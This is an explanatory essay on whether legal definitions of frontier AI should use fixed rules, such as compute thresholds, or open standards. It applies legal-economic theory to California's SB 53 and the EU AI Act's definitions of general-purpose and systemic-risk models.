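# Rules and Standards in Legal Definitions of Advanced AI

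## What are rules and standards, and why must a law define advanced AI?

A legislature that wants people to drive safely can set a speed limit of 100 km/h, or it can require drivers to travel at a reasonable speed. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty to drive reasonably a standard. Under the rule, driving at 101 km/h is illegal and driving at 99 is legal, whatever the weather. Under the standard, somebody has to decide whether the driver's speed was reasonable given conditions such as rain, traffic and bends in the road. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes the difference in terms of triggering facts. A rule ties a fixed legal result to facts that the lawmaker named in advance, whereas a standard requires the decision-maker to apply a general principle to the facts of each case.

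Laws on advanced AI also involve a choice between rules and standards. The European Union has one such law, the AI Act, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers three more in California, New York and Illinois. California's statute uses a rule. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), in the wording reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. An engineer with the training records can check that number in an afternoon. The AI Act uses a standard, attaching its strictest duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Applying that standard requires deciding which models are currently the most advanced, which of their abilities matter,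 and how close counts as a match. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the phrase refers to no fixed level of capability, so the threshold rises as models improve.

*General Characteristics of Rules*, by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1997), distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law gets its content before people act or afterwards. A legislature can write a rule that lists the hazardous substances no factory may release into the water, or it can write a standard that bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later which substances count. Kaplow treats the difference as one of degree. If everyone knows that the court will follow a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, the vague ban works almost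 exactly like a list. "High-impact capabilities" would also work like a rule if the Commission published a table of test scores and stuck to it.

Rules and standards are the two ends of a scale, and most real laws sit somewhere between them. A speed limit becomes more like a standard each time a judge excuses a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. Standards become more like rules just as often. Korobkin imagines a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once one court has held that an apartment without heating is uninhabitable, and later courts treat that holding as settled, the standard includes a rule that apartments must have heating.

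AI definitions mix rules and standards in the same way. The EU's standard is whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. EU law presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but lets the developer argue otherwise. California's rule also contains a standard. Its 10^26 threshold applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The statute doesn't define how broad the data set or how wide the range of tasks must be. That hardly matters for a large chatbot, but it could determine whether the law covers a huge model that predicts the weather.

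A precise definition can also be unfit for its purpose. A law covering every AI model whose name begins with G would be precise and easy to apply, but it would serve no useful purpose. A threshold based on a number of operations is far better because that number has some connection with what a model can do, but its precision is not evidence that the threshold is set at the right level.

### What a scope definition does

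A law must define "frontier model" because the phrase has no obvious boundary. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo by Mike Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, named seven models as the frontier in May 2026. It also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025, and that only a handful had passed California's. A company with the tenth-best model in the world would therefore be covered by the EU's threshold but perhaps not by the other two measures. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, leaving the term undefined would lead some companies to spend money on duties they do not have and others to break the law unintentionally, while the public would pay for more lawsuits and get less protection.

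A statute's definition of scope determines who owes the duties it imposes. However strict those duties are, they do not apply to a developer outside the definition.

A computation threshold can also let developers know before they spend the money whether the law will cover them. Training a very large model takes months and a great many chips reserved in advance, so a company usually knows roughly how much computation it will use. The AI Act relies on this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training has finished, and the Commission expects it to estimate its computation before the main run starts. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how complicated the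 test is, and whether an outsider could verify the answer. A standard tied to "the most advanced models" gives poor advance notice, since the comparison depends partly on what competitors release in the meantime.

Finally, the definition limits the regulator's power. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents involving frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services, but only encourages reports of incidents involving other foundation models. Officials worried about a model just below the threshold can ask about it, but they cannot use this duty to require a report. European officials have more discretion, because the Commission may designate a model below its numerical threshold if it finds the model as capable as the leading ones, or its impact as great.

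### Who writes the definition

Legislatures enact statutory definitions, while agencies issue regulatory definitions using powers the legislature gave them. The Institute for Law & AI points out that agencies can usually act faster and know more about the technology, but a statute carries more democratic authority and is harder to overturn in court. An agency can fill in detail but generally cannot override the statute's wording. Many laws combine a broad statutory definition with a more technical regulatory one.

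The statute determines how much of a definition an agency may change. The final version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have let a state agency replace the threshold of 10^26 operations from 2027. But the bill also required that the training cost more than $100 million, and only a new statute could have changed that figure. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the old one stands unless the legislature acts. In the EU, the Commission can itself amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a binding measure that adjusts the details of a law.

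The Commission's guidelines rank below all of these. They explain how officials interpret the AI Act and will enforce it, but they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines suggest 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it also generates language, or produces images or video from text. This test is not a statutory threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as "not an absolute rule".

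### Models, systems and developers

A law can define the thing it covers, the people it covers, or both. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines a "model" as the trained numerical weights and the source code, and a "system" as everything around them, such as the interface through which customers send requests and the calls to other software. It also notes that there is no agreed boundary between the two. SB 53, for example, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system".

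Sexton warns that laws written for models will not cover systems such as OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, which connect models to tools so that they can operate a computer. This is true of the software around the model, but the model itself may still be a frontier model, in which case whoever trained it still has the legal duties attached to it. However, a company that builds an agent around somebody else's model, without training anything itself, is not a "frontier developer" under California law, even if the agent is dangerous.

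The definition of the developer determines who has duties under the law, separately from the definition of the model. In SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so the status can begin before the model exists. A *large* frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Two companies could therefore train identical models and have different duties. Both would have to publish a basic report on release, but only the large one would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The AI Act uses the word "provider" for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This definition applies whatever the model's price and wherever the company is based, provided that it offers the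 model in the EU.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside the law's purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within that purpose. The Commission's guidelines contain an example of over-inclusion. A model trained to transcribe speech using 10^24 operations would meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, because it generates text and uses ten times the computation the test requires. But the model can only turn recordings into text, so the Commission concludes that it is not general-purpose. This corrects the error but makes the test less certain.

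Under-inclusion often occurs when a model gets its abilities from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a think-tank commentary, notes that the small model can inherit much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. If the law's purpose is to catch dangerous capability, it fails when a distilled model keeps the dangerous capability but stays below the numerical threshold. California's legislators knew of the general problem when they voted. They formally found that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

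Both errors come from using a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the law is meant to address. Computation is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so either link can fail. Raising or lowering the threshold mostly trades one error for the other. As Heim and Koessler explain, a low threshold may cover harmless models and a high one may miss risky models, and nobody knows with much confidence how risk rises with computation. A single threshold can also produce both errors at once, covering the transcription model and missing the distilled one.

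### Training compute and a worked example

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

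This total is a number of operations, whereas manufacturers give a chip's speed in operations *per second*. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so one week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, there is a simple approximation:

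C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. The six counts the operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the computer works out how to correct the parameters. The formula overstates the total for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, unless P counts just the active ones.

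Because the formula multiplies size by data, a bigger model does not always use more training compute. The Commission gives figures for two unnamed language models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

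Now take a sample model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's examples use Nvidia's H100 chips, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about twelve weeks to train the sample model.

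The sample model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. In the EU, its provider must notify the Commission and either accept the stricter duties or argue that the model is not among the most advanced. In California, it is not a frontier model, whatever its developer's revenue. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and an error of that size in either direction would leave the model on the same side of both thresholds. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens. Under other definitions and ways of counting, discussed in later sections, the model has a different legal status.

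## When does legal theory favour a rule over a standard?

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the best-known economic account of the choice between the two. It starts from the observation that working out what a law requires in a given situation costs money, whether a legislature does it beforehand or a court does it afterwards. A legislature that writes a rule pays for the studies, expert advice and hearings once, before anyone acts. If it writes a standard instead, it puts most of that work off. Companies then pay lawyers to guess what the standard will mean for them, and regulators and judges pay again to decide what it did mean. Rules therefore tend to cost more than standards to write, but less each time someone applies them.

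Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on how often the law will apply. If thousands of dry cleaners use the same solvent, it makes sense to study the solvent once and write a rule for disposing of it. If a single factory produces an unusual waste product once in ten years, a general standard banning unsafe disposal is enough, and a court can study the waste if a dispute arises.

### The break-even point

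The comparison comes down to one fraction:

n = (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) / (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)

The result, n, is the number of cases at which a rule and a standard cost the same. The standard is cheaper if fewer than n cases arise, and the rule is cheaper if more do.

Take some purely illustrative figures, in any unit of money. Writing the rule costs 20 and writing the standard costs 2. Applying the rule costs 0.3 per case, since someone only has to check a number, and applying the standard costs 3, since people have to argue about it. Then:

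n = (20 − 2) / (3 − 0.3) = 18 / 2.7 ≈ 6.7

The rule pays for itself by the seventh case. But this assumes that the rule always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and that these mistakes cost an average of 2 per case. Each use of the rule now costs 2.3:

n = (20 − 2) / (3 − 2.3) = 18 / 0.7 ≈ 25.7

The rule now breaks even at 26 cases. If the mistakes cost 2.7 or more per case, it never breaks even. Doubling the cost of writing the rule to 40 has a much smaller effect, since with no misclassification the rule still breaks even at about 14 cases. On these numbers, a drafter should worry more about how well the rule fits than about how long it takes to write.

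Officials also misjudge cases under a standard, so only the difference between the two error rates matters. If mistakes cost 1 per case under the standard and 2 under the rule, the break-even point drops from 26 to about 11.

Kaplow would also object to blaming rules as such for a bad fit. He separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be as complicated as the lawmaker likes, with separate thresholds for language models, weather models and speech models. It will then misclassify less, but take more work to write and to read. The loss of 2 per case therefore comes from using a simple rule, although every compute threshold now in force is a simple rule.

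The fraction doesn't account for whether people learn what the law requires before they act, which Kaplow considers important. Looking up a number is easy, so most people will do it. Predicting how an official will apply a standard may require expensive advice, and some people will act without it. When that happens, a well-written standard can influence behaviour less than a cruder rule.

### Few developers, expensive training runs

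For a definition of scope, a "case" is any occasion on which someone must decide whether the law covers a particular model or company. There are few such cases because very few companies train models near the frontier. In the worked example, the 30 or more models that Epoch AI placed above the EU's threshold would be easily enough to justify a rule that produced no mistakes, but barely enough to justify one that produced costly mistakes. The handful above California's threshold would not be enough to justify either. The costs in the example are invented, so it doesn't settle anything about the real laws. But with so few cases, a standard is at least a serious option, as it would not be for a tax that millions of people pay.

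The number of cases that help justify a rule may be smaller still, because many cases are obvious. A start-up training a small chatbot can tell without a lawyer that its model is not among the most advanced in the world, and the company with the best model can tell that its model is. Suppose that nine cases in ten are this obvious and cost 0.3 under either form, while the tenth costs 3 under the standard. The average cost under the standard falls to 0.57, and a mistake-free rule now takes 67 cases to break even. Only about seven of those 67 are hard, and the rule lowers costs only in those seven, so whether it breaks even depends on the number of hard cases.

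Fast change also favours a standard, because a rule must apply to enough cases to justify the work of writing it before the technology makes it outdated. If five hard cases arise each year, a rule that needs 26 must stay useful for more than five years. Few people who follow AI would expect a numerical threshold to last that long.

The expense of training, by contrast, favours a rule. The figure of 3 per case covers lawyers and officials, but not the cost of uncertainty to a developer that must reserve chips months ahead without knowing whether the finished model will fall under a law's strict tier. If this uncertainty leads the developer to delay or shrink the training run, the standard might cost 30 per case. The break-even point is then 18 / 29.7, or about 0.6 cases, so the rule is cheaper even if it applies to only one model.

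Uncertainty about whether a law applies matters more when its duties are burdensome. A company unsure of its status can comply as if the law covered it, and the uncertainty then costs no more than compliance. A duty to publish a safety framework is unlikely to decide whether a company starts a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but a duty to obtain a licence first might well do so. A regulator with enough staff to respond quickly can also reduce the uncertainty by answering developers' questions in advance, as tax authorities do for large transactions.

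### Assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that a legislature can learn where to draw the line if it spends enough on studies and hearings. For frontier AI, the link between computation and risk is so uncertain that this spending may produce only a respectable guess. The remaining uncertainty then leads to misclassification, which does the most damage in the worked example. This seems to be the best economic argument for a standard, because a standard leaves the line to be drawn later, when some of the missing facts will be cheaper to obtain.

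Precedent can also lower the cost of a standard. If the first decision settles the standard's meaning, as in Korobkin's example of the unheated apartment, the standard costs 2 to write, 3 for the first case and 0.3 for each case after that. Its total cost is then lower than the rule's for any number of cases. But a precedent about AI may not last as long as one about heating. A ruling that a certain model matched "the most advanced models" in one year gives little guidance on another model two years later, because the most advanced models have changed. A regulator that deals with only a few companies may also settle most questions in private, which leaves no ruling for anyone else to read.

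A standard also gets its full meaning only after somebody has acted. That is acceptable when a court can award compensation for a mistake, but less so when the law aims to prevent a catastrophe, since the first hard case might be the catastrophe. Finally, officials may be unable to find out what the developer knows, although the simple comparison assumes they can. The developer ran the tests and holds the records, and a standard gives it more opportunity to choose which of them officials see.

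### How much precision to buy

Kaplow was refining an older economic theory. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner treated precision as a matter of degree, which lawmakers choose by weighing benefits against costs. The main benefit is that fewer disputes reach court, because parties who predict the same outcome have little reason to litigate. Clear law also deters harmful conduct without deterring harmless conduct. The costs include gathering information, getting legislators to agree, losses from over- and under-inclusion, and revising detailed provisions when circumstances change. Ehrlich and Posner did not separate a law's precision from the time at which its content is set, which Kaplow later discussed under separate headings in his survey. A compute threshold is both precise and set in advance, so the older account still works well enough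 for it.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, based his list of costs loosely on theirs, but first he divided precision into three properties. A law is *transparent* if its words have a meaning that everyone in the relevant community accepts. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort. It is *congruent* if it produces the results that the policymaker wanted. His example is a law on the retirement of airline pilots, which aims to stop people flying once the risk of an accident outweighs the cost of training a replacement. One version bans pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, which was the actual American rule. Another bans anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables to disqualify pilots with particular combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors.

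The age limit for pilots is transparent, but it grounds healthy pilots and lets some unhealthy younger ones fly. The ban on unreasonable risk sounds congruent, but people will disagree about what it means. The medical tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are cumbersome to use. AI law has the same options. California's threshold of 10^26 operations resembles the age limit, and the EU's "high-impact capabilities" standard resembles the ban on unreasonable risk. A table of scores on tests of coding, biology and persuasion, with a cut-off for each combination, would resemble the medical tables, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

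Diver doubts that a compromise escapes these trade-offs. If the law exempts unusually fit pilots over 60, it has to define "unusually fit", and the original problem returns. Listing relevant factors under a vague standard helps little unless the law also says how much weight each factor gets. The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations has the same problem as the pilot exemption. A developer that contests it must argue under the open standard, which is the expense the threshold was meant to avoid, so the presumption keeps expenses low only while few developers contest it.

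Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by asking a sample of people to apply the law to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that match the policymaker's would measure congruence, the agreement among respondents would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He calls such measures expensive proxies, but they would not be very expensive for AI definitions, because a dozen lawyers and engineers could classify the same twenty models under the European and Californian texts in a few days.

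Several of his predictions bear on who writes AI definitions and how. When people can easily hide their conduct, the law needs transparent rules. This favours a numerical threshold for AI, since a company can train a model without telling anyone. When misclassification would have serious consequences, the law needs flexibility, which favours a standard. Bodies with many members, such as legislatures, should lean towards vague language because it is easier to agree on. California's legislators still agreed on a threshold, perhaps because they had already passed the same one in SB 1047 and did not have to debate it again.

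Diver also observes that officials write looser standards for issuing licences than for prohibiting conduct, because licensing decisions are few, complicated and often comparative, and licensing standards mainly address officials. Deciding whether a model belongs among the most advanced is also a rare, complicated and comparative judgement, so his reasoning seems to support the EU's standard. But a company that wants a licence applies and waits, whereas an AI developer has to classify itself before any official looks at the model. A definition that developers apply to themselves needs more of the transparency that Diver expects of prohibitions. His framework fits best with using a standard where an official designates a model, and a rule where the developer must come forward unprompted.

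### Who decides, and on what values

All these accounts add up costs without considering who decides, which is the main issue for Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law. His book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the customers, though some do not. A waiter who admits a quiet dog because it annoys nobody is consulting the reason behind the rule rather than following it. The generalisation is entrenched if he turns the quiet dog away anyway. A rule therefore makes a difference only in the cases where it gives a result that its purpose would not.

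By this test, the European Commission's figure of 10^23 is closer to evidence than to a rule in Schauer's sense, because the Commission makes an exception for speech transcription. California's 10^26 is entrenched, because a foundation model above it is a frontier model even if everyone agrees that it is harmless. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer describes a position between the two, in which rules from a recognised official source have presumptive but not conclusive force. He calls this "presumptive positivism" and thinks it describes the legal systems he knows best.

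The article concentrates on rules as a way to allocate power, and suggests that people often overstate their certainty and predictability. Whoever writes a rule takes a decision away from whoever applies it. On this view, a legislature should choose a number if it distrusts the agency's judgement or fears pressure on the agency from industry or a future government, and a standard if it trusts the agency to know more than it does. The accuracy of the number is almost secondary. California's refusal to let its Department of Technology change the definition makes sense as a decision to keep power in the legislature, although it looks wasteful if the only aim is to keep the definition accurate.

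Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, connects the choice between rules and standards to moral outlook. Private law, especially contract law, has long-running disputes over form, between rules and standards, and over substance, between individualism and altruism. Kennedy argues that these are two aspects of one conflict, which rests on contradictory premises. Those who favour rules tend to believe that people may pursue their own interests up to a known line and must look after themselves, while those who favour standards tend to believe that people should show each other some consideration that no list of prohibitions can capture. On the first view, a developer that stops training just below a threshold has done nothing wrong, but on the second it should have considered whether the model was dangerous.

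The link is easy to exaggerate. Industry groups sometimes want standards and safety advocates sometimes want numerical thresholds, depending on where the threshold is set. Kathleen Sullivan found something similar among judges in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), a study of the US Supreme Court's previous term. Justices with broadly similar politics split over form, some wanting fixed rules and others preferring tests that weigh the circumstances. In Sullivan's account, both sides appeal to fairness and utility, but supporters of rules also appeal to liberty and democracy, while supporters of standards appeal to equality and deliberation.

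In *Rules and Standards* (1985), Pierre Schlag pointed out that arguments for rules and for standards come in matched pairs. Each virtue of one form has a corresponding vice, so each side can answer the other indefinitely. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, has a good example in which two American judges disagree about railway crossings. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the duty of care at a crossing was clear enough for a fixed rule that drivers must stop and look. Benjamin Cardozo replied with situations in which stopping to look would be foolish. Holmes could have answered that these were exceptions and that juries are unpredictable, and the argument could have continued.

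In debates over AI thresholds, each argument for a rule or a standard meets an opposing one. A numerical threshold lets companies plan, but it also lets them stay just below it. A standard adapts to new technology, but its application also varies with who runs the agency. Treating every developer above 10^26 operations alike can be called fair because nobody gets special treatment, or unfair because their models differ. These arguments cancel out only while the discussion stays general. A drafter can choose between a rule and a standard by looking at the facts, such as how many developers there are, how well computation tracks danger, and how much expertise the agency has.

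### When rules give less certainty

Unlike all the writers discussed so far, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite denies that rules are always more certain than standards. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), he argues that rules give more certainty when the regulated activity is simple, stable and of modest economic importance. When it is complex and changing and large sums are at stake, he expects principles, his word for broad standards, to give more. His main example is tax. When the legislature writes a precise rule about a financial arrangement, advisers design a slightly different arrangement, and the legislature responds with another rule. Eventually there are so many rules that nobody can say how they apply in combination.

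His remedy, in *Making tax law more certain*, is for the legislature to enact overarching principles, including a general principle against avoidance, and then a set of rules for common transactions. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes priority. The rules are meant to help people apply the principles, whereas lawyers normally use principles to interpret rules.

The best evidence for the general claim comes from nursing homes. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) studied how inspectors enforced precise rules and vague standards, and found that they did not necessarily enforce the precise ones more consistently. They call this a "reliability paradox", since making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less reliable. An inspector with hundreds of precise rules cannot check them all, and different inspectors check different ones.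 A Star Tribune review of Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody* describes an Australian reform that scrapped hundreds of detailed requirements, such as 80 square feet of floor per resident, and required homes to provide a "homelike environment". Regulatory experts were alarmed, but the homes improved measurably. This is encouraging, but the reform followed a series of scandals, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the new wording.

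Frontier AI meets all of Braithwaite's conditions, since it is complex, fast-changing and enormously valuable. But his mechanism needs a thicket of rules, and a single compute threshold is only one rule. A thicket could develop if regulators have to add provisions on what compute to count, how to treat a model built from another model, and when to treat two training runs as one. The EU's structure is already fairly close to his proposal, because the standard of high-impact capabilities is decisive and the 10^25 figure only helps people apply it. California relies primarily on the number, and no broader principle can override it.

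### Two opposite applications to AI

Casey and Lemley (2020) take an extreme position against definitions in *You Might Be a Robot*. They say that nobody, including experts, has produced a decent definition of robots or AI, and that technical progress makes the job harder every day. They also cite legal definitions that ended up covering something other than what lawmakers intended. Insurance Journal (2019) highlighted one of their examples, the American laws that define a driver partly by where a person sits. Such a law may treat a front-seat passenger in a self-driving car, who is not steering, as its driver.

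Casey and Lemley first advise lawmakers to regulate behaviour instead of things, where possible. If a law must separate robots from everything else, they want judges to do it case by case, a method they call "Turing's Razor". They offer six functional criteria for these "I know it when I see it" decisions, and argue that courts are generally better placed than legislators to make them. If a definition is necessary, they think regulators should write it and it should be short-lived.

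The argument works better against the word "robot" than against a compute threshold. A threshold selects a few models by how much computation went into them, without defining AI, so it will not accidentally cover a phone or a thermostat. It even follows some of the advice about behaviour, since California defines a frontier developer by the act of training. The argument does apply to the terms used alongside the threshold, such as "foundation model" and "generality of output", and to the EU's "general-purpose". Leaving the whole question to courts would be much riskier, because a court cannot decide anything until there is a dispute, and the duties in frontier AI laws are supposed to take effect before anyone has a reason to sue.

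Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, are far more hopeful about writing specific rules. They recommend that governments start with high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply. They also urge regulators to build expertise quickly during this period. As safety practices mature, they think the law should probably contain more specific rules, such as a prescribed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. They accept that some requirements could be rules from the start, and that the right level of detail varies by requirement.

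The two proposals disagree about what experience will bring. Casey and Lemley expect AI to become harder to define, so they think any definition should be temporary. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to learn enough to replace broad principles with rules. But their argument is about duties, and they examine nine safety practices such as model evaluation, incident reporting and the protection of model weights. They do not ask whether the definition of which systems the law covers should also start as a principle, although they describe frontier AI with an open standard, as systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

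The argument does not carry over well. Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions, and one of them clearly supports a standard for scope as much as for duties, namely that people understand the risks poorly and that the risks change quickly. Others lose their force or point the other way:

| Assumption | For duties | For the definition of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Leave them room to do so | There is nothing comparable to invent, except ways out of the law |
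| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Supervise how they comply | A developer that judges its own status may decide that it is outside, and nobody will supervise it |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | They should not prescribe details too early | Checking a number takes less expertise than judging capabilities |
| Regulators judge company practices better than they write detailed rules | Let them review what companies do | They need to know which companies to review |
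| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | True of the largest companies | Less true of smaller ones near the boundary |

The remaining assumption is that many safety practices are still immature. Tests of dangerous capabilities are immature too, which makes it hard to base a definition on them now. This suggests that definitions should develop in the opposite order to duties, starting with a numerical threshold, because officials can check it, and moving to a capability test once such tests are reliable enough.

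A law can also use a rule for one part and a principle for another. California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for which developers need a risk framework, but lets those developers write the framework themselves. Principle-based duties of this kind depend on close supervision, and a regulator can supervise only companies it knows the law covers.

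## How does the European Union define general-purpose AI?

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for models. In the lower tier, providers of "general-purpose AI models" must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In the upper tier, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The lower tier's definition depends on how broad a model is. To enter the upper tier, a model must meet that definition and a second one, which depends mainly on how the model compares with its rivals.

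The relevant text of the AI Act is in Articles 3, 51 and 52 and Annex XIII. Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026 but changed none of these definitions. In Article 3, it only reworded "safety component" and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies. However, the amendment widened one consequence of the lower-tier definition. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now has exclusive power to supervise many AI systems built on such a model, including those where the model and the system come from different companies in one group.

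Very little of the text is a pure rule. In the table, "mixture" means an element that combines a fixed fact with a judgement.

| Provision | Element | Form | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) | "Significant generality" | Standard | A judgement about the model's breadth |
| Article 3(63) | Competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Standard | How many tasks, how different, and how well |
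| Article 3(63) | Suitability for a variety of other systems | Standard | A judgement, though rarely a hard one |
| Article 3(63) | Exception for research before release | Mixture | The purpose of the work, and the date of release |
| Article 3(64) | High-impact capabilities | Standard | Comparison with the most advanced models |
| Article 3(65) | Systemic risk | Standard | Whether the impact is "significant" and can spread "at scale" |
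| Article 51(1)(a) | Capability test | Standard | "Appropriate" tools and benchmarks, which the article does not name |
| Article 51(2) | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Mixture | A number, unless the provider rebuts it |
| Article 52(1) | Notice within two weeks | Mixture | A fixed period, which can start when the provider knows |
| Article 52(2) | Rebuttal | Standard | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments |
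| Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), Annex XIII | Designation | Mixture | Seven criteria, one of them with a numerical presumption |
| Article 52(5) | Reassessment | Mixture | A six-month wait, then new reasons |

### What makes a model general-purpose

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into various other systems or applications. The last condition excludes very little, since almost any model that accepts requests from other software would meet it. The first two conditions overlap, and the AI Act has no test for telling them apart. The word "competently" excludes models that attempt many tasks and do them badly. Article 3 now contains 70 definitions, including one of "AI system", but none of "AI model".

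The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". A self-supervised model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, instead of relying on labels added by people. The words "including where" introduce this kind of training as an example, not a requirement, so a model trained in another way can still be general-purpose. The definition also applies regardless of whether the provider offers the model as a download or through an online service.

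The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping until their provider places them on the market, meaning first makes them available in the EU. This gives the exception a clear end point, but it is hard to reconcile with the rules for the upper tier, under which a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model it is still training.

The Act's recitals, which explain the articles but do not replace them, come closer to a numerical definition. Under recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its July 2025 guidelines, a model should count as sufficiently general and competent if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Deciding what counts as "a large amount" still requires judgement.

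### The 10^23 test

The guidelines convert the recital into a figure of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which is about what developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The European Commission chose training compute because it combines parameters and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It thought it impractical to list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose, because such models vary so much. According to the Commission's *New JRC collection external scientific reports inform implementation EU AI Act* (2025), a pool of outside experts advised on how to categorise models while officials were preparing the guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an overview by the law firm DLA Piper, lists no other Commission guidelines on the scope of these duties as of July 2026.

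Recital 98 and the guidelines can classify the same model differently. Of the Commission's two language models discussed in the first section, the one with 3.8 billion parameters seems to be general-purpose under the recital, but its training compute is below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The one with 600 million parameters is too small under the recital but exceeds that threshold.

The consultation draft of April 2025 had set the figure at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final 10^23. In a footnote, the European Commission explains that several of the draft's reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that it decided they did not represent what the Act should cover because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. That is a sensible reason to base the figure on commercial models, but it has little to do with generality, since a university's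 model can be as general as a company's.

A model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Language can be text or audio, and text includes computer code. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather therefore does not qualify, however much compute it used. This requirement largely avoids the uncertainty that California's definition creates about a huge weather model.

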